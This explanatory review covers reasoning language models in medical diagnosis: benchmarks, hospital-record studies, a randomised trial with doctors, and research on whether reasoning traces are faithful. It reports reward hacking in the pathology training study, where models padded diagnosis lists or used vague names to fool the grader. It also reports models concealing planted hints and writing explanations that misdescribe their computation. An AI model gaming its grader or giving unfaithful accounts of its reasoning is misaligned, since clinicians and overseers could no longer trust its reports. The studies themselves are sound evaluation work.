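On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), these cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records. The system's lead was 33 points, compared with 47 on the journal cases, because the doctors did better and the system did slightly worse.

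Microsoft tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. IT之家 reports that the improvement came largely from stronger underlying models and that the panel added to it, much as in the preprint. But 83% is no higher than o3 reached with several panels in 2025. Either the journal cases leave little room for improvement or the test conditions changed.

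The news reports differ on the savings. IT之家 states that the system cost a third to a half as much as doctors, while 박 says the comparison was with existing systems. In the preprint, o3 in MAI-DxO was 19% cheaper than the doctors when it had a budget and 60% more expensive when it did not.

### DeepSeek-R1 asked least

Microsoft's preprint tested R1 but not its general counterpart, V3. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Its program picks a disease from a database of diseases and symptoms, and a language model writes a new patient with that disease, so no model can have memorised the case. GPT-5 played the patient and supplied the test results. The study tested each of 15 models on five sets of 300 patients, with at most 15 turns per patient.

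| Average per patient | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, % | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Turns | 3.86 | 5.71 |
| Symptoms or abnormal results found | 3.51 | 5.66 |
| Symptoms or abnormalities ruled out | 1.67 | 3.14 |

R1 gathered less evidence than any other model. Its requests were slightly better targeted than V3's, with positive findings making up 68% of what it learned, compared with 64% for V3, but it stopped asking sooner. With the retired teacher, R1 might ask the right question about her tooth and then diagnose endocarditis without waiting for the blood culture results.

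The paper's text describes R1 as the most efficient model, with an average of 4.41 turns, but the table lists 3.86. The table's figure is more likely to be right, because Qwen3-8B averaged 4.32 turns, which is fewer than 4.41.

R1 scored 5 points lower than V3 on accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance if the paper's standard errors (2.6 points for R1 and 2.8 for V3) are correct. However, 1,500 patients should give a standard error of only about 1.2 points. The published figures look more like the variation between single sets of 300 patients, in which case R1 probably was less accurate than V3.

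Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, took longer, averaging 6.57 turns, and had the highest accuracy, 72.9%. All 15 models, reasoning or general, took poor histories and expressed too much certainty. None scored above 3.8 out of 10 for the completeness of the history, or above about 4 out of 10 for acknowledging uncertainty. They rarely gave a provisional diagnosis or suggested waiting to see how the illness developed.

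### The size and direction of the reasoning premium

Zhan and colleagues call the gain from reasoning training the "reasoning premium". They tested 15 models on 468 cases twice, once with the whole record and once with only the patient's basic details and main complaint. In the second version, a model could make one request for information per turn, for up to ten turns. Having to ask lowered accuracy by an average of 12.75 points.

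The study gives no single figure for the advantage of reasoning models over general models, but it tested both kinds at similar sizes. The table shows the percentage of cases each model diagnosed exactly. The R1 imitators are small models that DeepSeek trained on examples written largely by R1.

| Model | Whole record given | Had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters (general) | 49.4 | 39.1 |
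| R1 imitator, 32 billion | 53.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion (reasoning) | 59.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion (general) | 42.5 | 34.0 |
| R1 imitator, 14 billion | 47.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion (reasoning) | 57.7 | 45.1 |

When the models had to ask for information, the Qwen3 reasoning models scored 9 and 11 points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, while the models trained to imitate R1 scored 5 and 11 points lower than theirs. Among the smallest models, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 16 points higher than Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and the R1 imitator scored 17 points lower than Qwen2.5.

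Qwen3's lead over Qwen2.5 is weak evidence that reasoning helps a model ask better questions. The lead was slightly larger when Qwen3 had the whole record, and Qwen3 is also a newer generation of model, trained on different text.

The R1 imitators are a much closer match for Qwen2.5, because DeepSeek built the two in the table on the same base models. Both beat Qwen2.5 by about four points when given the whole record, but fell behind it when they had to ask for information. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell by 23.7 points, the largest drop of any model, although the paper's text wrongly attributes the largest drop to the larger imitator. The smallest imitator is less informative because DeepSeek built it on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics.

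This reversal suggests that practice at reasoning about complete problems can make a model worse at finding out what information is missing. But DeepSeek trained the imitators on examples, almost all of them single questions with single answers, and gave them no reinforcement learning of their own. Zhan and colleagues incorrectly describe them as products of reinforcement learning. The imitators may also have struggled with the exercise's strict rules, such as the set format for requests. A model that breaks the format fails even if its medical judgement is sound.

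The team attributes the general drop in accuracy to inefficient questions and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it). Some of the drop was inevitable, though, because ten requests may not uncover everything in the full record. Many answers that had been fully correct became wrong rather than imprecise. The share of answers that came with three findings clearly supporting the diagnosis also fell by 24 percentage points.

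### Training a model to seek evidence

If the problem is that models practise only on complete cases, a developer could reward them for working with incomplete ones. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tried this in pathology, where a specialist examines tissue under a microscope and then orders further stains to identify a disease. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 959 cases with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1.

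The model lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. If the correct disease is in position i on the list, the reward is:

R = e^(−i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−j/τ)

The sum runs over every position j on the list, and τ sets how slowly the reward falls from one position to the next. With three diseases and τ = 0.8, the correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. With τ = 1.5, the rewards are 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The team used 0.8 for cases without test results, where extending the list from three diseases to six lowers the reward for a correct first choice only from 0.73 to 0.71. After the results arrive, τ rises to 1.5 and the same extension lowers the reward from 0.56 to 0.50, which pushes the model towards shorter lists.

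This formula still favours committing early to one diagnosis. The credits for all positions add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the listed diseases' probabilities. It can never exceed the probability of the most likely disease, which is the expected reward for naming that disease alone. A small bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that can tell the listed diseases apart gives the model a reason to list more than one. The trained model's first lists averaged 7.4 diseases, compared with 9.6 when the team used a simple right-or-wrong reward.

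Training also produced reward hacking. Models added the same rare diseases to every list, or used names so broad that the grading model accepted them for many different diseases. The team penalised such answers and checked each diagnosis against similar diseases that the original doctors had considered and rejected. A name that matched most of those received no credit because it was too vague.

The trained model included the correct disease in its first list in 64.8% of cases, about the same as the much larger reasoning model QwQ-32B (63.6%). Once it had the further results, it put the correct disease first in 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for QwQ-32B. Hua and colleagues suggest that using negative results to rule out diseases requires more knowledge and more rigorous logic. Their trained model outperformed the larger general model Qwen2.5-32B at both stages, so the training appears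 to have helped.

The experiment trained only part of what a doctor does. A language model judged whether the requested tests were suitable, but the model in training did not then receive the results of the tests it requested. The evaluation had two fixed stages, so the model also never had to decide when to stop.

### Whether reasoning training encourages early commitment

R1's training did not reward it for asking questions, which is a reason to expect it to settle on a diagnosis early. Its short consultations in *ClinDEF* fit this explanation, as do the R1 imitators' results, and the comparison with V3 makes the base model an unlikely cause. However, all of this evidence comes from DeepSeek's models, and R1 did benefit from extra rounds of requests for information in MedR-Bench.

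o3 had almost the opposite problem. It ordered more tests than any other model in Microsoft's comparison, judging by cost, but in some cases it chose them to pursue its first idea. More testing does not correct a wrong diagnosis if none of the tests could disprove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, asked a moderate number of questions and did well.

The evidence therefore supports the narrow conclusion that reasoning training on complete problems, as developers used it in 2025, does not reliably teach a model to identify which finding is missing or when it has enough information. This training probably made DeepSeek's models stop gathering information too early, but that is not a general effect of learning to reason at length. Some of the weakness seems easy to correct, because prompts alone led o3 to consider more alternatives and spend less.

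### What the simulators leave out

The simulated patients are unusually helpful. The one who drank hand sanitiser said so as soon as the panel asked, while a real patient might be confused or ashamed and deny it. The Gatekeeper also replies in clinical language, so the doctor model does not have to work out what a patient means by "a funny turn". A simulator will also report a heart murmur on request, whereas a real doctor would have to hear it.

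Every patient in these benchmarks has a disease to find. Microsoft's journal cases include nobody who is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that was not there. The only penalty for investigating everyone thoroughly on such a benchmark is the cost of the tests, but in a clinic this approach would put many healthy people through scans and biopsies.

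The price of a test does not reflect the wait for results or the harm to the patient. Simulated results arrive immediately, whereas real blood cultures take days, and the doctor must decide whether to start antibiotics in the meantime. A biopsy can be painful and carries a risk of bleeding.

The cases are also tidier than most real ones. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, models that had to ask for information diagnosed more than half of the cases based on examination questions, but fewer than 35% of those based on published case reports, which contain more irrelevant detail. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose emergency records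 Brodeur and colleagues used to test o1.

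## Hospital records and trials with doctors

Hospital records test models on the notes, test results and missing information of real admissions, which simulated consultations do not. In a large South African study, every model's diagnoses were closer to the experts' than those of the hospital's own doctors. In experiments, doctors also diagnose more cases correctly when they can consult a reasoning model. But these experiments did not give other doctors a matched general model for comparison, so they show the benefit of having a model without showing how much reasoning training contributes.

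### Ten models on a South African hospital's records

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. About four-fifths of the patients came from adult internal medicine and the rest were children. The models received the notes, vital signs and laboratory results as text, and the scans and radiologists' reports as images. Earlier studies of records were much smaller, with 76 emergency patients in the o1 study and 47 admission notes in Yang and colleagues' study.

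Panels of two senior specialists reviewed 300 of the 539 records. Each specialist read the record alone, and the pair then agreed on a diagnosis, a differential and the reasoning behind them. The team chose 139 of these cases roughly at random and the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most about them. The team had already excluded simple cases and those without an essential test, such as a suspected stroke with no brain scan, so even the randomly chosen cases were harder and better documented than the average admission.

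There were more than 10,000 results, too many for doctors to mark, so three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the panels' conclusions. All three were among the ten models being tested, but the team found no sign that they favoured their own answers. Their scores were about a point lower than the specialists'. The last column of the table gives the percentage of cases that scored below 2, which means serious harm to the patient is likely.

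| Source of diagnosis | Diagnosis score | Safety score | Serious risk, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 3.36 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 3.29 | 3.43 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 3.40 | 10 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.32 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.17 | 3.34 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 2.98 | 3.06 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.96 | 3.10 | 15 |
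| o4-mini | 2.96 | 3.00 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.91 | 2.98 | 18 |
| Ward doctors | 2.72 | 2.54 | 22 |

The safety score estimates what would happen if doctors treated the patient for the proposed diagnosis instead of the panel's, but nobody judged actual treatment plans. By this measure, even the best models' diagnoses would have put about one patient in ten at serious risk, though the panel may have been wrong in some of those cases.

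The ward doctors' low scores may partly reflect how the comparison was set up. They were writing brief notes for colleagues on a busy ward, while the models were answering a prompt that asked for a full diagnosis and differential. The models also had the full assembled record, including results that the doctors may not have had when they wrote their diagnosis. Choosing cases by disagreement with the ward could also have exaggerated the gap, but the gap persisted among the 139 more typical cases, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.45 for diagnosis and the ward doctors scored 2.88.

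The hospital's most senior panels re-examined 20 cases in which the models and the first panel of specialists disagreed most. GPT-5.1 scored 3.29 overall against their verdicts, and the first panels scored 2.57. Bassett and colleagues treat this as evidence that the best models can outperform specialists. However, these were the cases in which a panel was most likely to have erred, and the senior doctors saw the models' diagnoses before deciding, which may have swayed them.

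### Reasoning, price and the correlation of 0.85

The study does not cleanly compare reasoning models with general ones. Bassett and colleagues describe the ten models as a mixture of expensive reasoning models and cheap "non-reasoning" ones, but o4-mini, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning are all cheap reasoning models. The two Claude models are the most likely to have answered without reasoning first, because the team left their optional thinking setting at its default. One nearly tied with o3, and the other came last.

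Price was a poor guide to quality. The cost per case varied about fiftyfold, yet GPT-5 mini came within 5% of the best model's overall score for about $0.02 a case. The team estimated that a two-doctor panel in Africa would cost between $2 and $40. The Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of patients because Anthropic accepted no more than 100 images per request.

The three marking models also scored the explanations that the models gave for their diagnoses. Diagnosis and reasoning scores were closely correlated (Spearman's ρ = 0.85) across a reported 3,033 case-model pairs. That total cannot be right, since ten models and 300 cases allow at most 3,000 pairs, and the results table lists 2,734 responses.

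The correlation does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although Bassett and colleagues conclude that it does. The reasoning score depended on how well the explanation matched the panel's. If the panel diagnosed endocarditis in the retired teacher, a model that chose lymphoma would have given the wrong explanation almost by definition. Bassett and colleagues also state that the marking models were never given the panels' reasoning. If so, those models had little basis for judging an explanation except the diagnosis it supported. A model that recognised a familiar pattern and then wrote a sensible justification would score well on both diagnosis and reasoning.

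### From examinations to treatment decisions

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test built from 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, an American database of hospital records. The model is given the patient's diagnoses, so the test measures treatment decisions. In one task, the model identifies the drugs missing from a prescription list. In the other, it picks the procedures the patient underwent. Each question has eight options and may have several correct answers. Some of the wrong drugs interact dangerously with a correct one.

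GPT-5 with thinking scored highest, at 64.1%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 61.3%. GPT-4o, a general model, scored 50.6%. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 18 points on drugs and 9 points on procedures. The larger lead on drugs might reflect careful checking for drug interactions, but GPT-5 is also newer and has more knowledge.

Ren and colleagues report that models score much lower on MR-Bench than on examinations. The best small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1% on MedQA's licensing-style questions and 43.6% on MR-Bench, a difference of 34.5 points. They did not test the leading models on the examinations, but R1 has scored 92% and o1 95% on American licensing questions, which suggests a gap of around 30 points for such models too.

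Part of that gap comes from the format. Random guessing gets a five-option question right one time in five, but a question that asks for the exact set of correct options out of eight has 255 possible answers. The answer key is also just what the hospital did, so a model that chose an equally good drug would be marked wrong.

Comparing small medical models with the models they started from is more informative, because the format is the same for both. The table shows how many percentage points each gained from training intended to improve its medical reasoning.

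| Model | Starting model | Gain on MedQA | Gain on MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 | 20.5 | 8.8 |
| AlphaMed, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| m1, 7 billion | Qwen2.5 | 13.7 | −1.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 7 billion | Qwen2.5 | 8.2 | 0.6 |

Less than half of the examination gain carried over to MR-Bench for the models built on Llama, and almost none did for those built on Qwen2.5, which already did much better on it than Llama. The most likely reason, which Ren and colleagues also suggest, is that the models' training questions came mostly from examinations.

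### A randomised trial in rare diseases

A trial can show whether doctors make use of a model's knowledge. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), doctors diagnosed cases with the help of RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers started with a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 and fine-tuned it on about 154,000 rare disease cases, two-thirds of them synthetic.

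DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning for these cases. When it missed a diagnosis, the researchers gave it the answer and it generated a new explanation, so some of RaDaR's training examples justify a diagnosis that R1 had not reached on its own. In a second stage, the researchers trained RaDaR to prefer reasoning that ended in the correct diagnosis over reasoning that didn't.

The trial randomised 84 doctors in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology from 28 Chinese hospitals, and 76 finished it. They had a median of four years' experience. The team grouped the doctors by department and experience, then randomised them in pairs and gave both members of each pair the same five cases. All 50 cases described patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital with a confirmed rare disease. Each description stopped before the diagnosis or any decisive test, such as a genetic result.

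Every doctor first diagnosed the cases unaided and then tried again with help. The control group could search the internet but was told not to use any language model. The other group could use both the internet and RaDaR.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help, % | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Correct with help, % | 28.0 | 49.4 |
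| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence, % | 27.1 | 65.9 |

RaDaR raised doctors' accuracy by 21.4 percentage points compared with internet search (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct answer in every five cases. More doctors seem to have dropped out of the RaDaR group, but this cannot explain the result. If 42 doctors started in that group and the six who left had got every case wrong, the group's average accuracy would still be about 42%.

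RaDaR reduced the number of errors, but doctors who used it were much more confident in their wrong diagnoses. Doctors in the RaDaR group were confident but wrong in about 33% of all diagnoses, compared with 19.5% in the control group. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order the test that would reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues call for safeguards against overconfidence.

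The trial cannot show whether RaDaR's specialised training was worthwhile, because no group used a model without it. On a larger set of patients from the same hospital, the correct diagnosis was among RaDaR's first five in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for R1 and 62.1% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Doctors might therefore have done nearly as well with R1. The trial also included nobody with a common illness, so it could not measure false alarms.

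The same gap affects the team's study of 113 past patients, all of whom eventually received a rare disease diagnosis. RaDaR processed each patient's records visit by visit and listed up to ten possible diagnoses each time. In 61% of cases it listed the disease before any doctor had recorded a suspicion of it, with an average lead of 1.9 months. That could spare some patients a long search, but a clinic would also have to investigate the wrong suggestions, which the study did not count.

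### Other studies with doctors and patients

Radiologists improved by a similar amount with DeepSeek-R1. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, their accuracy on brain MRI cases rose from 74.6% to 90.6% when they saw R1's diagnoses and reasoning, and their reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. Junior radiologists gained most, but they were also the main reason accuracy did not improve for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The study cannot separate the benefit of the diagnoses from that of the reasoning because the radiologists saw both together.

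*Bridging the experience gap* found that R1 also helped junior anaesthetists. With its help, there was no longer a statistically significant difference in safety between them and their seniors, though this doesn't prove the two groups were equally safe. The model's errors included wrong doses and overlooked reasons not to give a drug.

A model that lists possible diagnoses well may still leave the doctor the hardest decision, which is choosing among them. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for patients with acute poisoning, DeepSeek scored 4.98 for its differentials, which is almost certainly close to the maximum. Physicians were significantly better at stating the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right diagnosis among the alternatives rather than put it first.

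According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients of a Boston clinic described their problems to a Google chatbot up to five days before their appointments, and its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to up to six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved the appointments.

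Studies like these are a small part of the literature. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* found 176 papers on clinical decisions and treatment planning published between January and November 2025. Of these, 120 were cross-sectional, which in this field usually means that researchers gave a model a set of questions once and marked the answers. Another 22 used past records. Only nine were prospective, including two randomised trials, and the reviewers found no randomised trial that measured outcomes important to patients.

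Hospitals are already using DeepSeek without waiting for such trials. The review cites a report that nearly 90 large Chinese hospitals had deployed it, with a fortyfold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. That figure measures administrative efficiency, not whether diagnoses improved. In one emergency triage study that the review describes, R1 was correct in 48.4% of cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, was correct in 73.8%.

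### Why an accurate model may not improve care

Doctors can gain little from access to an accurate model. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily have been due to chance. The doctors with access evidently ignored much of the information GPT-4 could have provided, or never asked for it.

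Whether advice helps depends on which advice the doctor accepts:

gain in accuracy = a × P(doctor wrong, model right) − b × P(doctor right, model wrong)

Here a is the share of useful corrections that the doctor accepts, and b is the share of harmful ones. Suppose that out of 100 patients, only the model diagnoses 30 correctly, only the doctor diagnoses 10 correctly, and both diagnose 50 correctly. The doctor alone scores 60% and the model alone scores 80%. A doctor who accepts a fifth of both kinds of correction scores 64%, and one who accepts four-fifths of both scores 76%. A doctor who accepts four-fifths of the useful corrections and a fifth of the harmful ones scores 82%, which is better than the doctor or the model alone.

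A reasoning trace could help the doctor tell good advice from bad, for example by showing that the model overlooked a murmur. But if the trace makes right and wrong answers equally convincing, it will raise both a and b. The confident errors in the RaDaR trial make this a concern, although the trial did not test whether the reasoning text caused them.

Time is another obstacle. RaDaR saved the doctors no time, even though they received cases that were already typed up. In Johannesburg, the researchers had to transcribe paper records and have physicians check them before any model could process them. A ward doctor would have to do that work between patients or rely on software to do it.

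A model working from a record is also limited to what somebody noticed and wrote down. Bassett and colleagues discovered this by accident, after realising they had supplied the radiologists' reports as unreadable, low-resolution images. The models still had the scans, but six of the seven compared on both versions scored worse without readable reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 3.28 to 2.90. These models relied partly on a radiologist's interpretation, which a hospital without enough radiologists might not have.

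### Trial arms that would isolate reasoning training

A trial could separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of having a model by randomising doctors to four groups. The first would use only ordinary resources, the second would add a general model such as DeepSeek-V3, the third would add R1 with its reasoning trace hidden, and the fourth would add R1 with the trace visible. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the value of R1's reasoning training, provided that both models gave answers of similar length in the same interface. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether reading the trace improves doctors' diagnoses or only makes them more likely to accept R1's answers.

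Such a trial would have to be large. The number of doctors needed in each group is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the doctors' scores and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The RaDaR team assumed a σ of 24 points and a δ of 16, which gives its planned 35 doctors per group. The difference between two related models is likely to be much smaller, and a δ of five points would require about 360 doctors per group. Giving each doctor more than five cases, or having each doctor use both models on different cases, would reduce that number considerably.

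Even a large trial on written cases would measure only diagnostic accuracy. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to randomise doctors or wards during ordinary work, include people with minor illnesses, and record how soon patients got the right treatment and how many had needless tests.

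## How researchers test whether a reasoning trace reflects the computation

Showing doctors R1's reasoning trace might improve their diagnoses even if the trace were unrelated to how R1 reached its answer, because a list of sound reasons is useful. But a doctor who wants to know whether the model overlooked a murmur, or just copied a colleague's guess, needs a faithful trace, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test for this by changing the question, changing the trace or looking inside the model, because nobody can check it by reading the trace alone.

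### Correct, convincing and faithful

A reasoning trace is correct if its medical statements and diagnosis are right, convincing (or plausible) if it persuades a reader, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Each property can occur without the other two.

A reasoning trace can be faithful, convincing or correct without being either of the other two. Suppose the notes on the retired teacher with endocarditis include a stray remark, "probably lymphoma", and a model diagnoses lymphoma because of it. The trace "The notes mention lymphoma, so lymphoma" would be faithful but wrong and unconvincing. A fluent argument from her tiredness, poor appetite and evening fevers that attributes the murmur to anaemia would be convincing but neither correct nor faithful. If the remark had said "probably endocarditis", the model might have copied that and added a jumble of true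 facts about heart valves, half in English and half in Chinese. That trace would be correct but neither convincing nor faithful.

### What the text carries and what it leaves out

To produce each token, a model calculates many internal numbers, called activations, but only the chosen token appears in the text. The text can therefore leave out most of the computation or misdescribe it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the computation was a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

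Written steps can still help a model reach its answer, because the model reads them back as it continues. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, showed this with a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and the model must track a series of swaps. When Alibaba's Qwen3-14B wrote down the arrangement after each swap, it solved almost every problem, even with 24 swaps. Without written steps, no model could handle four or more swaps. The 12 most capable averaged 4.1%, about the same as guessing among the 24 possible arrangements (4.2%).

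Xin then replaced one arrangement in the model's written steps with a wrong one. Qwen3-14B gave the wrong answer that followed from the false arrangement at least 97% of the time, so it was using the text as its memory. The smallest Qwen3 model did this less than a fifth of the time, mostly because it could not track the swaps. Diagnosis may depend less on written steps than this puzzle does, since a model can often recognise a disease without working through a sequence.

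### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the cue. Barez and colleagues describe an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option they had picked.

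Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, using hints such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]". According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on one, and R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages should not be applied to current models.

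Even R1's rate of acknowledging hints varies between studies. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models and found that R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time. Its hints were more explicit than those in the earlier test, the version of R1 may have been newer, and the judge may have applied a looser standard. The judge alone can make a large difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, one way of classifying the traces gave 68.3% and another gave 98.9%, which moved the model from seventh place to first.

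How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The clinical equivalent of the second hint might be a chatbot's own earlier diagnosis in the patient's record.

Barez and colleagues also cite a matched comparison by Chua and Evans, in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and the general model V3 only 7%. Reasoning training therefore seems to make models disclose more, even though R1's rewards for reasoning did not depend on what the trace contained.

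When researchers plant a hint that changes a model's answer, a trace that omits the hint is missing a potentially important influence. Finding the hint in the trace shows only that the model disclosed that one influence. It doesn't show whether the rest of the trace reflects the computation, or whether the trace omits influences that nobody thought to plant.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

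Another approach is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a general model of 175 billion parameters to reason, then cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

The first two changes test whether the reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the answer was settled. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems.

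Replacing the reasoning with dots tests whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens to compute with, and it brought no improvement. Rewording the reasoning tests whether its exact phrasing carries hidden information, and this made almost no difference to accuracy. These results may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with meaningless filler tokens learned to use them.

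Lanham found that on seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Xin found instead that larger models relied more on their reasoning steps. The findings are compatible because larger models could answer many of Lanham's questions directly, but none could solve Xin's longer puzzles without writing out their reasoning. Models seem to depend most on written reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without it but manageable with it.

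Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a correct solution and made the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of trials in which Google's Gemma 2 and one of the models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 then gave a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | R1 imitator, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9 | 5.1 |
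| MMLU, exam questions | 22.3 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 40.9 | 16.8 |

Gemma was more likely to follow a false step on harder questions. The 40.9% estimate is probably too high, because when people checked a random sample of Gemma's answers to the hardest questions, they found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. But the pattern also appeared within MMLU, where the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

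A model can reach the right answer by correcting a false step in its reasoning, as a doctor would want, or by ignoring the reasoning. The R1 imitator's low rates could result from either. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two, but the split depended heavily on how they instructed the model that did the labelling.

Deleting a step has a similar problem. If researchers remove the murmur from a trace about the retired teacher, the model can still read about it in the case description, so the diagnosis may stay the same even if the murmur was decisive.

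In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning steps that 16 models wrote, and treated how often the answer changed as a measure of genuine reasoning. On school mathematics, the answer changed 4% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning is what makes the steps matter.

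Their data do not support that conclusion well. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as trained by reinforcement learning, changed its answer only 11% of the time. The two "R1" models in the study had learned by imitating examples. o4-mini's results also seem to reflect a technical fault. When it classified film reviews as positive or negative from a single step of its reasoning, its answer matched the original only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would match about half the time. The researchers' program probably failed to get a readable answer in most of those trials.

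If altering a trace changes the answer, the text was influencing the model. This result doesn't show whether the trace includes everything important, or whether the model wrote each step for the reason it gives.

### Looking at activations

With an open model, researchers can examine the computation more directly. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the model's activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and ran them at each point in a trace. They also used another language model to judge from the same text whether the trace had reached an answer.

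On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before it was apparent from the text. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe for R1 was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In one of these, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probe and the reader improved at about the same rate as R1 reasoned, so the reasoning probably contributed to the answer. The contrast between the two sets of questions was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

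Boppana and colleagues argue that when a model writes that it is reconsidering or has realised something, the statement reflects real uncertainty. Such steps were about twice as common in traces where the probe's predictions were less confident, but they also appeared in the confident traces and did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. A "wait" in R1's trace is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but weak evidence of when or why the model's answer changed.

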